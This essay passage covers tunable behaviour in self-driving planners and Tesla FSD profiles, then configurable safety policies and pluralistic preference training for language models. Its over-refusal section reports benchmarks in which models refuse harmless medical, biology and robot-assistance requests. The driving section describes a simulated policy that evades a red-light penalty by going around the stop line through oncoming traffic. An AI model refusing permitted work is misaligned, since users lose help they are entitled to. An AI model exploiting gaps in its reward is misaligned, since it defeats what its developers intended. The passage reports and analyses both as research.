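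Let both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of 1 s, a possible acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² behind and 8 m/s² ahead. Then

d = 25 + 1 + 27²/8 − 25²/16 ≈ 78 m.

The familiar two-second gap is 50 metres at this speed. With cars 5 metres long, a lane carries about 1,640 cars an hour at the two-second gap and about 1,080 at the RSS distance of 78 metres, a third fewer. Human drivers may also move into the longer gap, and the automated car has to drop back each time.

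Much of the extra distance comes from assuming that the rear car brakes half as hard as the front one. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s², the distance falls to 48 m. If the front car might stop instantly, as it would on hitting a wall, it rises to 117 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave such values to discussion with regulators. Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that a car that follows the rules is mathematically proven to avoid collisions. But the proof depends on its assumptions, and a car on ice may not manage even 4 m/s².

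### The freezing robot problem

If a planner assumes looser limits on what other road users might do, it may find no safe way forward. Engineers call this the freezing robot problem.

If people are standing all along both kerbs of a street 12 metres wide, and a car allows for each of them to walk in any direction at 2 m/s, it has to assume that any of them could be in the middle of the road within three seconds. If the car needs four seconds to drive past them, it has no path that is safe against everything they might do, even if they are all waiting for it to go. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that worst-case planning doesn't need accurate predictions of behaviour, but is a known cause of freezing in dense crowds.

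People also adapt to a car that always gives way. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) describes how pedestrians quickly learn that they can step in front of such a car at any time.

One passenger's experience in San Francisco sounds similar. In *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025), Michele Riva said his car kept moving through quieter streets, even with people crossing, but stopped at a busy junction with dead lights and many pedestrians. He believed it didn't know what to do. Waymo says instead that the stalled cars were waiting for a person's answer, but either way they held up the traffic behind them.

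### Planning for less than the worst

The simplest response is to narrow the assumptions, as RSS does with its limits on braking. *Safe Interactive Motion Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Optimal Control* (Börve, Murgovski and colleagues, 2025) proposes learning the limits from recorded encounters. Its planner estimates how likely another driver is to go first, then plans for the worst probability in a range around that estimate.

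Suppose the estimated chance that the other driver will go is 10%, with a range that extends to 20%. Crossing carries a penalty of 100 if the other driver goes too, and waiting carries a penalty of 25. Even at 20%, the expected penalty for crossing is only 20, so the car crosses. If the planner treated the other driver as certain to go, the expected penalty for crossing would be 100 and the car would wait. Börve and colleagues had not finished their simulations when they described the method. Its guarantee also assumes that people behave as they did in the recorded encounters, which is doubtful at a junction where the lights have just failed.

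Other planners account for the way people make room for a merging car. An ordinary planner predicts where everyone will go and then looks for a gap, without considering how they might respond to the car. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) describes a planner that considers many possible manoeuvres, predicts how others would respond to each, and compares the results for safety and progress. If it wrongly predicts that others will make room, the car may move over when there isn't enough space.

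*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) treats the encounter as a game in which each side would rather go first but both lose badly in a collision. If a pedestrian loses 1 unit by waiting and 1,000 in a collision, stepping out is worthwhile unless the chance that the car keeps going is above one in 1,000. A pedestrian therefore has no reason to wait for a car that always stops. The paper fits such a model to people as they interact with a real vehicle, though so far only as a proof of concept. Deterring pedestrians this way requires some real chance of a collision, and a regulator could hardly license a car on those terms.

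Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, let the level of caution change during the encounter. Their car doesn't know how aggressive or attentive the other driver is. It summarises its confidence in a number called clarity,

β = 1 / (1 + variance),

where the variance measures its uncertainty about the other driver. It then considers the worst part of the range of possible safety margins, using CVaR, and requires the average margin there to be at least

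h + κ (1/β − 1),

where h is a basic margin and κ sets how much extra the car demands when it is unsure. At a variance of 1, clarity is 0.5 and the extra margin is κ. If the variance falls to 0.25, clarity rises to 0.8 and the extra margin shrinks to a quarter of κ.

The planner also rewards actions that reveal what the other driver is like, and this reward shrinks as the planner becomes more certain. A car might edge forward, detect the other driver slowing down, and then merge with a smaller margin. A car whose planner uses a fixed margin could remain stuck even after the other driver had made room.

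Across 5,000 simulations, the method succeeded in 94.6% of lane merges and 93.2% of crossings at junctions without signals, and collided in 1.2% of merges and 1.4% of crossings. Wang and colleagues report that it had the highest success rates and lowest collision rates of the methods they compared. About 4% of merges and 5% of crossings ended without success or a collision, so the car presumably still got stuck sometimes. More than one collision in 100 encounters would be intolerable on a real road, and the results are better evidence of how the methods compare than of whether any of them is safe. The planner can also fall short of the margin at a penalty.

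### Counting the cost of a stop

Wang and colleagues' planner penalizes the vehicle's own loss of speed, but not the delay to anyone behind it. In San Francisco, most of the harm came from that delay to others. A rule for deciding when to consult remote staff could take it into account.

Let p be the probability that going ahead without an answer leads to an accident, and H the harm if it does. Let w be the expected wait in minutes and c the harm from blocking the road for one minute. If an answer would remove the risk, the car should wait for one only when

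p H > c w.

With H = 1,000 and c = 1, the car should ask if p is above 0.0005 when the expected wait is half a minute, but only if p is above 0.08 when the wait is 80 minutes. At a quiet junction where p is 0.01, it should ask on an ordinary day and drive on in a blackout. In a crowd, where an accident could seriously injure someone, H might be 100,000. With the same p, the car should wait even 80 minutes, because the expected harm is 1,000 from going and 80 from waiting. If an ambulance is behind the car, c is much higher and the car needs to get out of the way. City dispatchers know where ambulances are going, and they can use the DMV's electronic closures to tell the fleet.

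A car can often do better than cross or stand in the junction. If it can pull over to the kerb, c is close to zero and a long wait does little harm. Smith has argued for years that industry standards should set minimum requirements for where an automated car may stop when it can't continue. He adds that a car arguably doesn't qualify as Level 4 if it simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver wouldn't. *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026), a survey, describes planners that predict where a robot is likely to freeze, before the robot gets there. A robotaxi could similarly stay out of a crowded junction until it has room to leave on the other side.

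The remote staff may also be unreachable. Koopman argues that after this blackout, regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could take down the mobile network as well as the traffic lights, and then adding remote operators would not shorten the wait. A car that needed their answer would stay in the junction until someone came to move it.

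## Driving policies with an adjustable style

The right moment to pull out in traffic depends partly on who is in the car. A passenger about to miss a train and one with a bad back may want different things from the same gap in the same lane. A simple score for each manoeuvre captures the difference:

score = w_t × seconds saved − w_c × discomfort,

where w_t and w_c are the weights on time and comfort. Merging now saves 6 seconds at a discomfort of 2, and waiting scores 0. With weights of (1, 1), merging scores 6 − 2 = 4, so the car should merge. With weights of (0.25, 1), it scores 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the car should wait. The traffic is identical in both cases and only the objective differs, as it did for the van and the bus.

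A driving policy is the function that turns what a car observes into its next action. Risk-conditioned predictors take a level of caution as an extra input. A reward-conditioned policy instead takes the weights of the reward function, so one trained network can drive for passengers who prefer different styles.

### Learning to drive among copies

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained a policy of this kind at Apple without any recordings of human drivers. The policy learned through self-play, interacting with copies of itself, as earlier programs did to master chess and Go.

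Their simulator, Gigaflow, places up to 150 road users at random on one of eight maps and gives each a destination. A single neural network controls them all, from pedestrians to lorries. For each road user, the network receives the nearby roads, traffic lights and vehicles, the size and handling of the body it controls, the destination, and a set of weights that the simulator draws at random for that episode. The reward is a weighted sum,

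R = Σ α_k r_k.

The terms r_k cover reaching the destination, collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, lane position, red lights and a few other things. The α_k are that road user's own weights on these terms. Training makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the network predicted, and less likely if it led to less.

Randomizing the reward weights during training produces drivers that behave differently. Some will do almost anything to avoid a collision, and a rare few will drive against the traffic. The network also learns how to drive under each combination of weights, so its style can be changed without retraining. For example, lowering the weight on red lights makes the policy more likely to run them.

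Each road user has to deal with others whose weights and destinations it cannot see. To make this harder, the simulator sometimes hides other vehicles from up to 5% of road users and makes up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the reported cost of under $5 per million km, a run costs less than $8,000.

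### Benchmarks the policy never trained on

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy on three public benchmarks without training on any of them, and it beat the best earlier result on each. CARLA has simulated routes of 1 to 3 km with staged hazards. nuPlan and Waymax use scenarios that start from recorded traffic and last 8 to 14 seconds. In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault.

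Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), at the University of Tartu in Estonia, have since tried to build a similar system for their own city. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, they trained two networks, each about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, on a map of Tartu. Training was also on a smaller scale, with 57 years of experience for one network and 630 for the other. All scores in the table are out of 100.

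| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Tartu, 630 years | Tartu, 57 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, standard test routes | 93 | 30 | 29 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 27 | 17 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 18 | 23 |
| Waymax, combined score | 99.2 | 93.6 | 96.4 |

The Tartu networks differ from Gigaflow in too many ways to isolate one cause, but self-play evidently doesn't produce a good driver by itself. Some failures came from the reward, which penalised a car for crossing the stop line at a red light. The line covered only the lane entering the junction, and in 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers examined, the car had driven around it through the oncoming lane. Most of the other violations arose because CARLA defines a violation differently from the simulator.

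The benchmarks also leave out much of what makes driving hard. Replaying the human driver's recorded actions in Waymax produces collisions in 0.61% of scenarios, because the simulated traffic doesn't react as the real traffic did. That rate is higher than Gigaflow's, so at this level the score partly measures the benchmark's own flaws. nuPlan ignores red-light violations, while CARLA penalises them almost as heavily as collisions, so the two reward different driving behaviour.

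Gigaflow's policy also receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly. According to *Pictura* (2026), few or no on-board sensors could supply this information. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to simulated images, but Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say their work shows nothing yet about physical roads.

They measured an average of 3 million km between incidents in their own simulator, after setting every road user's weights to favour safety. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but they drive in real traffic, which includes people with other priorities.

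### Whether the weights change the driving

None of the three benchmarks tests whether changing the weights changes the style as intended. Sisask and colleagues checked this by recording what happened during the last tenth of training.

Lane position followed its setting closely. Cars left the road more often when the penalty for doing so had a weight under 0.25. Above that, a higher weight made no difference, so a passenger who moved such a slider from 0.5 to 1 would notice no change.

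The weight on collisions ranged from 0 to 1. Drivers with a weight below 0.1 made up about a tenth of the traffic but were involved in 49% of collisions. A pair of vehicles that included such a driver was therefore at least four times as likely to collide as a pair that didn't. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because drivers with a weight below 0.5 carried on after a crash and could crash again. The other driver's weight made little difference, so even careful drivers had little protection in these pairs.

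Weights also can't adjust behaviour that the reward leaves out. The Tartu reward had no term for giving way at a stop line. In 63 staged encounters, the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road 59% of the time, and hiding the stop lines changed the outcome only once. The policy had not learned priority rules, so no setting of the weights would make it follow them.

### Tesla's five speed profiles

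Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, already lets drivers choose a driving style. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but a person has to watch the road and be ready to take over. In 2021 it offered three styles, Chill, Average and Assertive, as Cristovao reported in *Tesla introducing Autopilot driving styles with 'FSD Profiles'*. The owner's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, now lists five.

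| Profile | Speed | Lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth | Below the speed limit | More conservative than Chill |
| Chill | That of the slower lanes | Few changes |
| Standard | Normal, adjusted to traffic | Not specified |
| Hurry | Faster | More changes |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry | More changes |

The Model 3 version of Tesla's manual describes Sloth slightly differently, as driving at or below the speed limit. Neither version gives a top speed or a following distance for any profile. According to release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, FSD sets its speed based on the profile, the speed limit and the surrounding traffic; this speed may differ from the limit, and the driver is always responsible for it.

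Tesla drivers used to set a maximum speed with a scroll wheel on the steering wheel, but the scroll wheel now selects the profile. In *Tesla's FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, a Larry's World columnist objects to the change. The complaint illustrates a limit of weights, however the profiles work inside Tesla's software.

If the earlier example also included a gentler merge that saves 1.5 seconds at a discomfort of 1, it would suit a passenger who wants to save time but can't bear a discomfort above 1. But no pair of positive weights would make the car choose it. The gentler merge beats waiting only if w_t/w_c is above 2/3, and the quick merge beats the gentler one whenever that ratio is above 2/9. The car therefore needs a separate limit on discomfort, like the speed limit needed by a driver who wants to keep up with traffic but never exceed 65 mph.

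### The regulator's questions

Shepardson (2025) reports that NHTSA asked Tesla for information about Mad Max mode in October 2025, after drivers said on social media that cars using it exceeded speed limits. The agency said the person behind the wheel is fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* cites reports of cars driving at least 15 mph over the limit and failing to stop at stop signs. Police seem to agree with NHTSA about responsibility, since TechRadar's *'I wasn't driving'* reports that FSD users have received speeding tickets.

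NHTSA had already opened a wider investigation that month into traffic violations by cars using FSD. The investigation covers about 2.88 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), and Claims Journal (2025) counts 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. NHTSA set out to assess how well FSD detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). Tesla asked for more time in January 2026 because it still had 8,313 records to review by hand, and NHTSA (2026) extended some deadlines to 23 February. In March the investigation was one of three federal inquiries into FSD, according to Electrek.

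Tesla has kept Mad Max but made Sloth the default. Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) reported the change in January and suggested it would calm first-time users, who can be alarmed when the car exceeds the speed limit soon after they engage FSD.

A newer case involves cars with no supervising driver. On 9 October 2026 NHTSA began reviewing a petition which alleges that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) covers about 1,000 vehicles and lists four reports and no crashes. The agency classes the software in these cars as an automated driving system, meaning that it does the driving itself, so NHTSA can't give the answer it gave about Mad Max, and somebody at Tesla has to decide how fast the car may go.

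### Choices that put others at risk

Suppose the quick merge forces the driver behind to brake, a harm of 5 units on the same scale. The hurried passenger still scores the merge at 4, but the total for both people is −1. If passengers set all the weights, the car still merges. The developer could instead add a third term for harm to others, fix its weight, and let passengers set only the weights on time and comfort.

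The best argument for letting people choose a driving style is that they already choose one when they drive themselves. Two careful, law-abiding drivers can differ in how quickly they accelerate and how often they change lanes, and few people think the state should dictate these choices. An FSD user also supervises the car and is responsible for what it does. If its only style is too timid, some users may switch it off. The *Larry's World* columnist believes that an attentive driver is safer with FSD than without it. MotorBiscuit quotes a user, whose praise Tesla reposted, recommending Mad Max to anyone running late.

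A pedestrian gains nothing from that driver arriving on time and had no say in the choice of profile. The Tartu results suggest that the pedestrian's own caution might not help much either, although they concern simulated vehicles. Tesla's position is also awkward, because it holds drivers responsible for the car's speed after removing their way to set a maximum. Drivers can still brake or take over, but they can't know in advance what speed Mad Max will choose, and they know far less about it than Tesla, which designed and named the profile.

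Whether passengers should control a setting seems to depend more on who bears the consequences than on whether the setting concerns "style". A passenger can reasonably choose a scenic route, a slower start or fewer lane changes. Speed above the limit, the gap to a cyclist and the response to a red light impose risks on people outside the car, so law and safety engineering should limit them. Liu and colleagues' advice to restrict users of adjustable language models to a validated range of settings would also suit cars.

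Some settings will still be disputed. Sloth may be comfortable for its passenger but infuriate the drivers it delays. A regulator might reasonably tolerate that delay but refuse to let Mad Max follow other cars more closely, because delay and injury are different kinds of harm, even if an engineer can combine them in one score.

### Laws and customs that change at a border

In *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2025) propose a way to adapt one driving model to many places and vehicles. They argue that a single behaviour for the whole world is neither likely nor desirable. Countries differ in traffic law and in technical matters, such as the messages that roadside equipment sends to cars. They also differ in customs, such as when drivers honk or give way to pedestrians, and in views about how to distribute risk in an emergency.

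The proposal starts with a general model trained in simulation with a full set of good sensors. In the first stage, experts from a country watch possible trajectories in many traffic scenes and rate each from 0 to 1. A separate reward model learns to predict those ratings, and the developer tunes the driving model to score well on it. In the second stage, the developer adapts the tuned model to a particular vehicle, which may have fewer sensors or heavier brakes. Companies would also share dangerous cases, labelled as relevant to everyone, one country or one type of vehicle.

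The reward model would make the weights depend on context without anyone having to write them down. Experts might rate a short gap highly at a busy roundabout and poorly outside a school, and the model would learn both. Ullrich and colleagues have not tested the proposal, and they leave open how many ratings a country would need, who would pay for them and how finely to divide the map. National borders are too coarse for the United States, where the rules on turning right on red differ between San Francisco and New York.

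A single rating can also hide disagreement. If half the experts give a pushy merge 0.9 and half give it 0.1, it averages 0.5, the same as a merge that everyone rates 0.5. More seriously, a single rating mixes law with custom. Ullrich and colleagues list tolerance of traffic violations among the cultural differences, and experts in a country where speeding is common may rate it highly. A developer could avoid this by checking trajectories against written rules separately and using ratings only to choose among the lawful ones.

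Tests in Belgium show what can go wrong without local adaptation. *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that when the road-safety group Johanna.be tested FSD around Brussels, the system exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones. According to *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026), the car averaged 44 km/h in 55% of the zones and displayed the wrong limit in 90%, even though it had correctly read a 30 km/h sign moments before. It also repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists on cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids this, and the supervising driver had to step in several times.

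The Belgian results suggest that at least some of the speeding may happen because FSD uses the wrong limit, since an average of 44 km/h would be legal where the limit is 50. Jalopnik argues instead that FSD must be choosing to break the law, because Tesla's cameras can read signs. If FSD is using the wrong limit, a more cautious profile would help only by accident, and the fix is to make the software apply a 30 km/h sign to the whole zone.

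The difference in speed affects the safety of anyone crossing the road. With a one-second reaction time and braking at 7 m/s², a car travelling at 30 km/h stops in 13.3 metres. A car that started at 44 km/h is still moving at about 42 km/h after the same distance. The faster car takes 38 seconds less to travel a kilometre.

### Learning one person's style

A car could also learn its passenger's weights from experience instead of asking for them. A common assumption is that people usually, but not always, prefer the option with the higher score:

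Pr(passenger accepts the merge) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

The hurried passenger, with a score of 4, accepts the merge without complaint 98% of the time. The passenger who values comfort, with a score of −0.5, does so 38% of the time. If the car initially treats the two types as equally likely, one accepted merge raises the probability that its passenger is in a hurry to 72%, and one complaint lowers it to 3%. A complaint is therefore much more informative than silence, which is even less informative if the passenger is asleep.

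The harder problem is that the same person can be hurried on Monday and relaxed on Sunday. If half of this passenger's trips are hurried and half are relaxed, they accept 68% of merges overall. A car that fits one fixed style to that record will infer weights of about (0.46, 1), give the merge a score of 0.75 and make it every time. This suits only the hurried trips, and a longer record would not help. Tesla's profiles have a similar weakness because the car keeps the last selected profile for the next drive. Someone who chooses Mad Max to catch a train will get it again on a relaxed Sunday drive unless they change it.

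The car therefore needs weights that depend on context, for instance w_t = 1 when a train leaves soon and 0.25 otherwise. Speech is a natural way to supply the context. A language model could turn "I'm going to miss my train" into a higher weight on time and pass it to a reward-conditioned policy, but the policy must have been trained with that weight as an input. Liu and colleagues found that, with language models, a description in words works poorly without such training. The language model should not change the weights on collisions and red lights, however late the passenger is.

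Self-play already uses simple rewards that depend on context. Gigaflow applies a small penalty for every moment of driving but suspends it while a car is stationary, which makes cars wait more readily at junctions. In the Tartu reward, the penalty for hitting another vehicle is C(1 + 0.1v), where C is the driver's weight on collisions and v is the speed in metres per second. The penalty at 50 km/h is about 2.4 times the penalty at a standstill. In both cases the context is something the car can measure about itself, and neither experiment tested a change in what the passenger wants.

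So far, experiments with human data have mostly aimed to make policies drive like people in general. *SPACeR* (2025) describes the gap between self-play and human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using these policies on real roads, because a car that maximises its own reward may do things nobody around it expects. It therefore adds a reward for behaving as a large model of human traffic predicts.

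A small amount of human driving data can reduce collisions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a policy trained by self-play on 100 maps caused collisions in 28.9% of tests against rule-based traffic. Adding 30 minutes of human driving lowered this to 16.8%, but adding three hours lowered it only to 21.8%. Map variety had a larger effect, since training on 1,000 maps without human data lowered the collision rate to 5.8%.

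One person can record half an hour of driving on the way to work. But those recordings taught a policy how people drive, and the way someone drives doesn't reliably show how they want to be driven. A person who brakes late when driving may want a much gentler ride as a passenger.

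## Safety rules for language models that differ by deployment

Companies train their language models to refuse harmful requests, usually under one policy for every user. That policy can be too strict for a crime novelist writing a convincing murder scene or a hospital pharmacist asking about fatal doses, and too lax for a children's homework service.

All three may send the same words, and a model that receives only the words has to treat them alike. For that model, a move from the hospital to the homework service is a concept shift. As with turning right on red, the fix is to add the missing context to the input, in this case the operator's safety rules.

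### Needless refusals in recent models

Recent models rarely refuse ordinary health questions. In *HealMed* (2026), a test of open-ended medical questions in nine languages, GPT-5.4 declined 0.06% of the questions and Gemini 3 Flash declined none. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 conversations about mental health, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 refused any. Fable 5 refused three and Opus 5 refused ten, or 1.6%. Opus 5's refusals mostly concerned psychiatric medication and clinicians' requests about patient care, so a clinic would probably see a higher rate.

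Refusals are much more common in biology. Claude Fable 5 refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of the items on five of eight benchmarks, according to *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026). On medical exams, its refusals were concentrated in basic science, such as anatomy and receptor pharmacology. On rare disease diagnosis, it refused nearly all cases of inborn metabolic disease but answered far more cases of adult autoimmune disease. A metabolic clinic could find this model useless even if the model's refusal rate across all users were low.

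Refusing harmless instructions doesn't seem necessary for safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 models harmless instructions for a robot that assists patients. The models refused 11.9% of these instructions on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. Models that obeyed fewer harmful instructions did not refuse more harmless ones.

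*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses 47 protein-design tasks and varies only the target, which is a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or one from the most tightly controlled organisms and toxins. Refusal rates across 19 models ranged from 0.6% to 94.9%. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the highest rate. To reach it, Kimi must have refused at least 84% of the requests about harmless proteins, even if it refused every request about a pathogen or toxin.

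Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests that any model should refuse. Kimi refused them every time, while Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once in 75 attempts. A laboratory that switched from Kimi to either of these would replace a model that is too strict with one that is too lax. One model can also have both faults. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) cites an earlier healthcare test, CARES, in which models both complied with harmful requests and refused safe ones.

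Weidener and colleagues rate each model by how much more often it refuses requests about the riskiest targets than requests about harmless ones. Grok 4.20 ranks first, with a gap of 79 percentage points. But even the riskiest requests describe legitimate research. The operator of a public website might want a model to refuse them, while a vaccine laboratory would count each refusal as an error.

### Safety rules written into the prompt

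Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Safety Alignment*, train one model to follow many safety configurations. A configuration is a plain-language description of what a particular deployment allows, placed in the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's first message). One configuration, for a game studio, permits blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs.

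The model has to learn from its training data that an answer can be right under one configuration and wrong under another. The researchers started with about 40,000 prompts and sorted their risks into eight categories, such as violence and privacy violation. A configuration can permit any combination of these categories, which gives 256 possibilities. The researchers worded each one in ten ways, for a total of 2,560 configurations. They then paired each prompt with four configurations, including some that allowed its risks and some that didn't. GPT-4o and a version of it with most of its refusals removed wrote several answers for each pair.

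A language-model judge helped give every answer an error score. Each permitted risk adds a small error, a failure to answer adds a medium one, and each forbidden risk adds a large one. Suppose these errors are 0.1, 1 and 3. Under the novelist's configuration, a violent scene has an error of 0.1 and a refusal has an error of 1, so the scene is the better answer. Under the homework service's configuration, the scene has an error of 3, so the refusal is better.

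Zhang and colleagues used the scores to build 122,000 pairs, each containing a better and a worse answer. They first trained the model to imitate the better answers, then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

A judge tests the result by giving each answer a helpfulness score h between 0 and 1 and a safety mark f, which is 1 if the answer obeys the configuration and −1 if it doesn't. The final score is in effect the average of h × f, with refusals counted as zero. The test has 3,200 prompts. Some configurations resemble those in training, while others involve weapons, drugs or sexual content, which the training configurations left out.

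| | Familiar: helpful, within the rules | Familiar: helpful, against the rules | Familiar: score | New: helpful, within the rules | New: helpful, against the rules | New: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, configuration in the prompt | 32.8% | 0.8% | 0.264 | 28.7% | 1.8% | 0.212 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, configuration and five examples in the prompt | 28.6% | 1.8% | 0.217 | 20.2% | 3.0% | 0.141 |
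| Llama 3.1 8B after the new training | 52.0% | 5.2% | 0.408 | 42.8% | 8.0% | 0.293 |
| The same, checking its own answers | 45.5% | 3.0% | 0.368 | 36.6% | 4.0% | 0.274 |

On familiar configurations, training nearly doubled the share of Llama's answers that were helpful and followed the rules, but it also nearly tripled the share that were helpful but broke the rules. In the score, one good answer cancels one violation, which may suit a game studio better than a homework service.

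Let k be the number of good answers needed to make up for one violation. On familiar configurations, the trained Llama model beats the prompted one if 52.0 − 5.2k > 28.6 − 1.8k, which means k < 6.9. On new configurations, it does so only if k is below about 4.5. An operator who sets k at 10 should therefore prefer the prompted model. If the trained model also checks its own answers and withholds those that break the rules, it stays ahead until k reaches about 14 on familiar configurations and 16 on new ones.

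People also judged the answers to 200 hand-written prompts for five realistic deployments. The trained model's answers were helpful and followed the rules 77% of the time, and were helpful but broke them 8% of the time. One configuration, for a book publisher in Arab and Islamic regions, forbids alcoholic drinks. Asked for a story about someone who opens a bar, the model wrote about a bar that serves juice, coffee and tea. The model had particular trouble with requests that were only partly allowed, though the test had just 21 of these.

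These experiments used models from 2024, and newer ones may follow a written configuration better without special training. The wording of a system prompt can still matter a lot. When Weidener and colleagues tried four other system prompts on 36 of their requests, refusal rates varied by 27 to 87 percentage points in the three non-Anthropic models, but by at most 7 points in the two Anthropic models. The researchers suspect that Anthropic's refusals come from the system through which customers access the model, not from the model itself. If so, an operator's configuration would have little effect on them.

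### A classifier that reads the operator's policy

An operator can also leave the chat model unchanged and check its inputs and outputs. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a model for this purpose. It takes the operator's written policy and a message or conversation, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. The operator decides what to do with the verdict. A gaming forum could use the model to find posts about cheating, and a review site could use it to find fake reviews.

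A conventional safety classifier is trained on thousands of labelled examples and never receives the policy itself, so changing the policy requires retraining. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator only has to edit the policy text.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model got 46.3% of cases right, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking and 52.2% for OpenAI's internal tool. These figures understate accuracy on individual policies, because the models had to apply several policies to each text, and a case counted as right only if every label was correct. If each text had five policies and errors were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each policy.

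OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a model that reasons about each message. Such reasoning is also slow and takes a lot of computing, so the company uses smaller, faster classifiers to select the content that its own reasoning tool examines.

A filter can make a lax deployment stricter, but it can't make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Zhang and colleagues tested a Llama model with fewer built-in restrictions and a perfect filter, which removed every answer that broke the rules. Only 38.3% of its answers on familiar configurations were helpful and within the rules. Training the same model to follow configurations raised this to 47.6% without a filter, but another 6.0% of its answers broke the rules. An operator who needs both helpful answers and strict limits may want to use a configurable model and filter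 its answers with a classifier.

### Training on users who disagree

Users may want different answers even within the same operator's rules. Developers usually train on users' judgements with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer tunes the language model to score well on the reward model. Using one reward model for everyone pools their preferences.

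Suppose 70% of users value answer X at 1 and answer Z at 0, while the other 30% value X at 0 and Z at 1. Both groups value answer Y at 0.6.

| | Majority (70%) | Minority (30%) | Average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 |

Pooling picks X, which has the highest average. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) includes an impossibility result for aligning a model with diverse preferences through a single reward. Its alternative uses a separate reward model r_g for each group g and trains the language model π to maximise the lowest expected reward:

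max over π of min over g of E[r_g(x, y)],

where y is the model's answer to prompt x, and a further term keeps the model close to its original version. This is the language-model counterpart of group DRO, and it picks Y. The early experiments used GPT-2 and a model with 7 billion parameters.

*MPO* (2025) relates this objective to a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, with the weights chosen to make the sum as low as possible. In the example, Y beats both X and Z when the majority's weight is between 0.4 and 0.6. Pooling instead gives the majority a weight of 0.7, its share of users.

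Whether X or Y is the better choice depends on what a value of 0 means in practice. If X is a joke that the minority finds dull, its higher average seems worth having. If X is medical advice that the minority can't use, Y is easier to defend. Comparison data may not show which case applies, because someone who slightly prefers Y and someone who finds X intolerable may both choose Y.

A method can also be robust without protecting any group. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026) guard against errors in the estimated rewards by subtracting an amount κ from each answer's estimated reward, with a larger κ for answers that appear in few comparisons. This multiplies each answer's probability under ordinary DPO by exp(−κ/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, where β sets how closely the model stays to its original version. For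 example, if β is 1 and two answers are equally likely under DPO but have κ of 0.1 and 0.7, the second becomes e^−0.6 ≈ 0.55 times as likely as the first.

In a simulated grid with risky and safe actions, the method reduced violations by 73% and raised the total reward by 6.9%. On a small language model, its accuracy on human preferences stayed at 0.58. Even if the method worked well, it would not help the minority in the example, because with plenty of comparisons from both groups, κ would be small for every answer and the method would still pick X.

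A developer can instead condition the model on the user, so that it gives X to the majority and Z to the minority. Suppose the model identifies a user's group correctly with probability a, whichever group the user belongs to. Each correct identification gives the user a value of 1 and each mistake gives 0, so the average value is a. Conditioning this way beats pooling only if a is above 70%, the accuracy of assuming that every user belongs to the majority.

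The model can do better by using Y when it is in doubt. Suppose identification is 65% accurate, and the model gives X to users it places in the majority and Y to everyone else. The average value is

0.7 × (0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.6) + 0.3 × (0.65 × 0.6) = 0.719,

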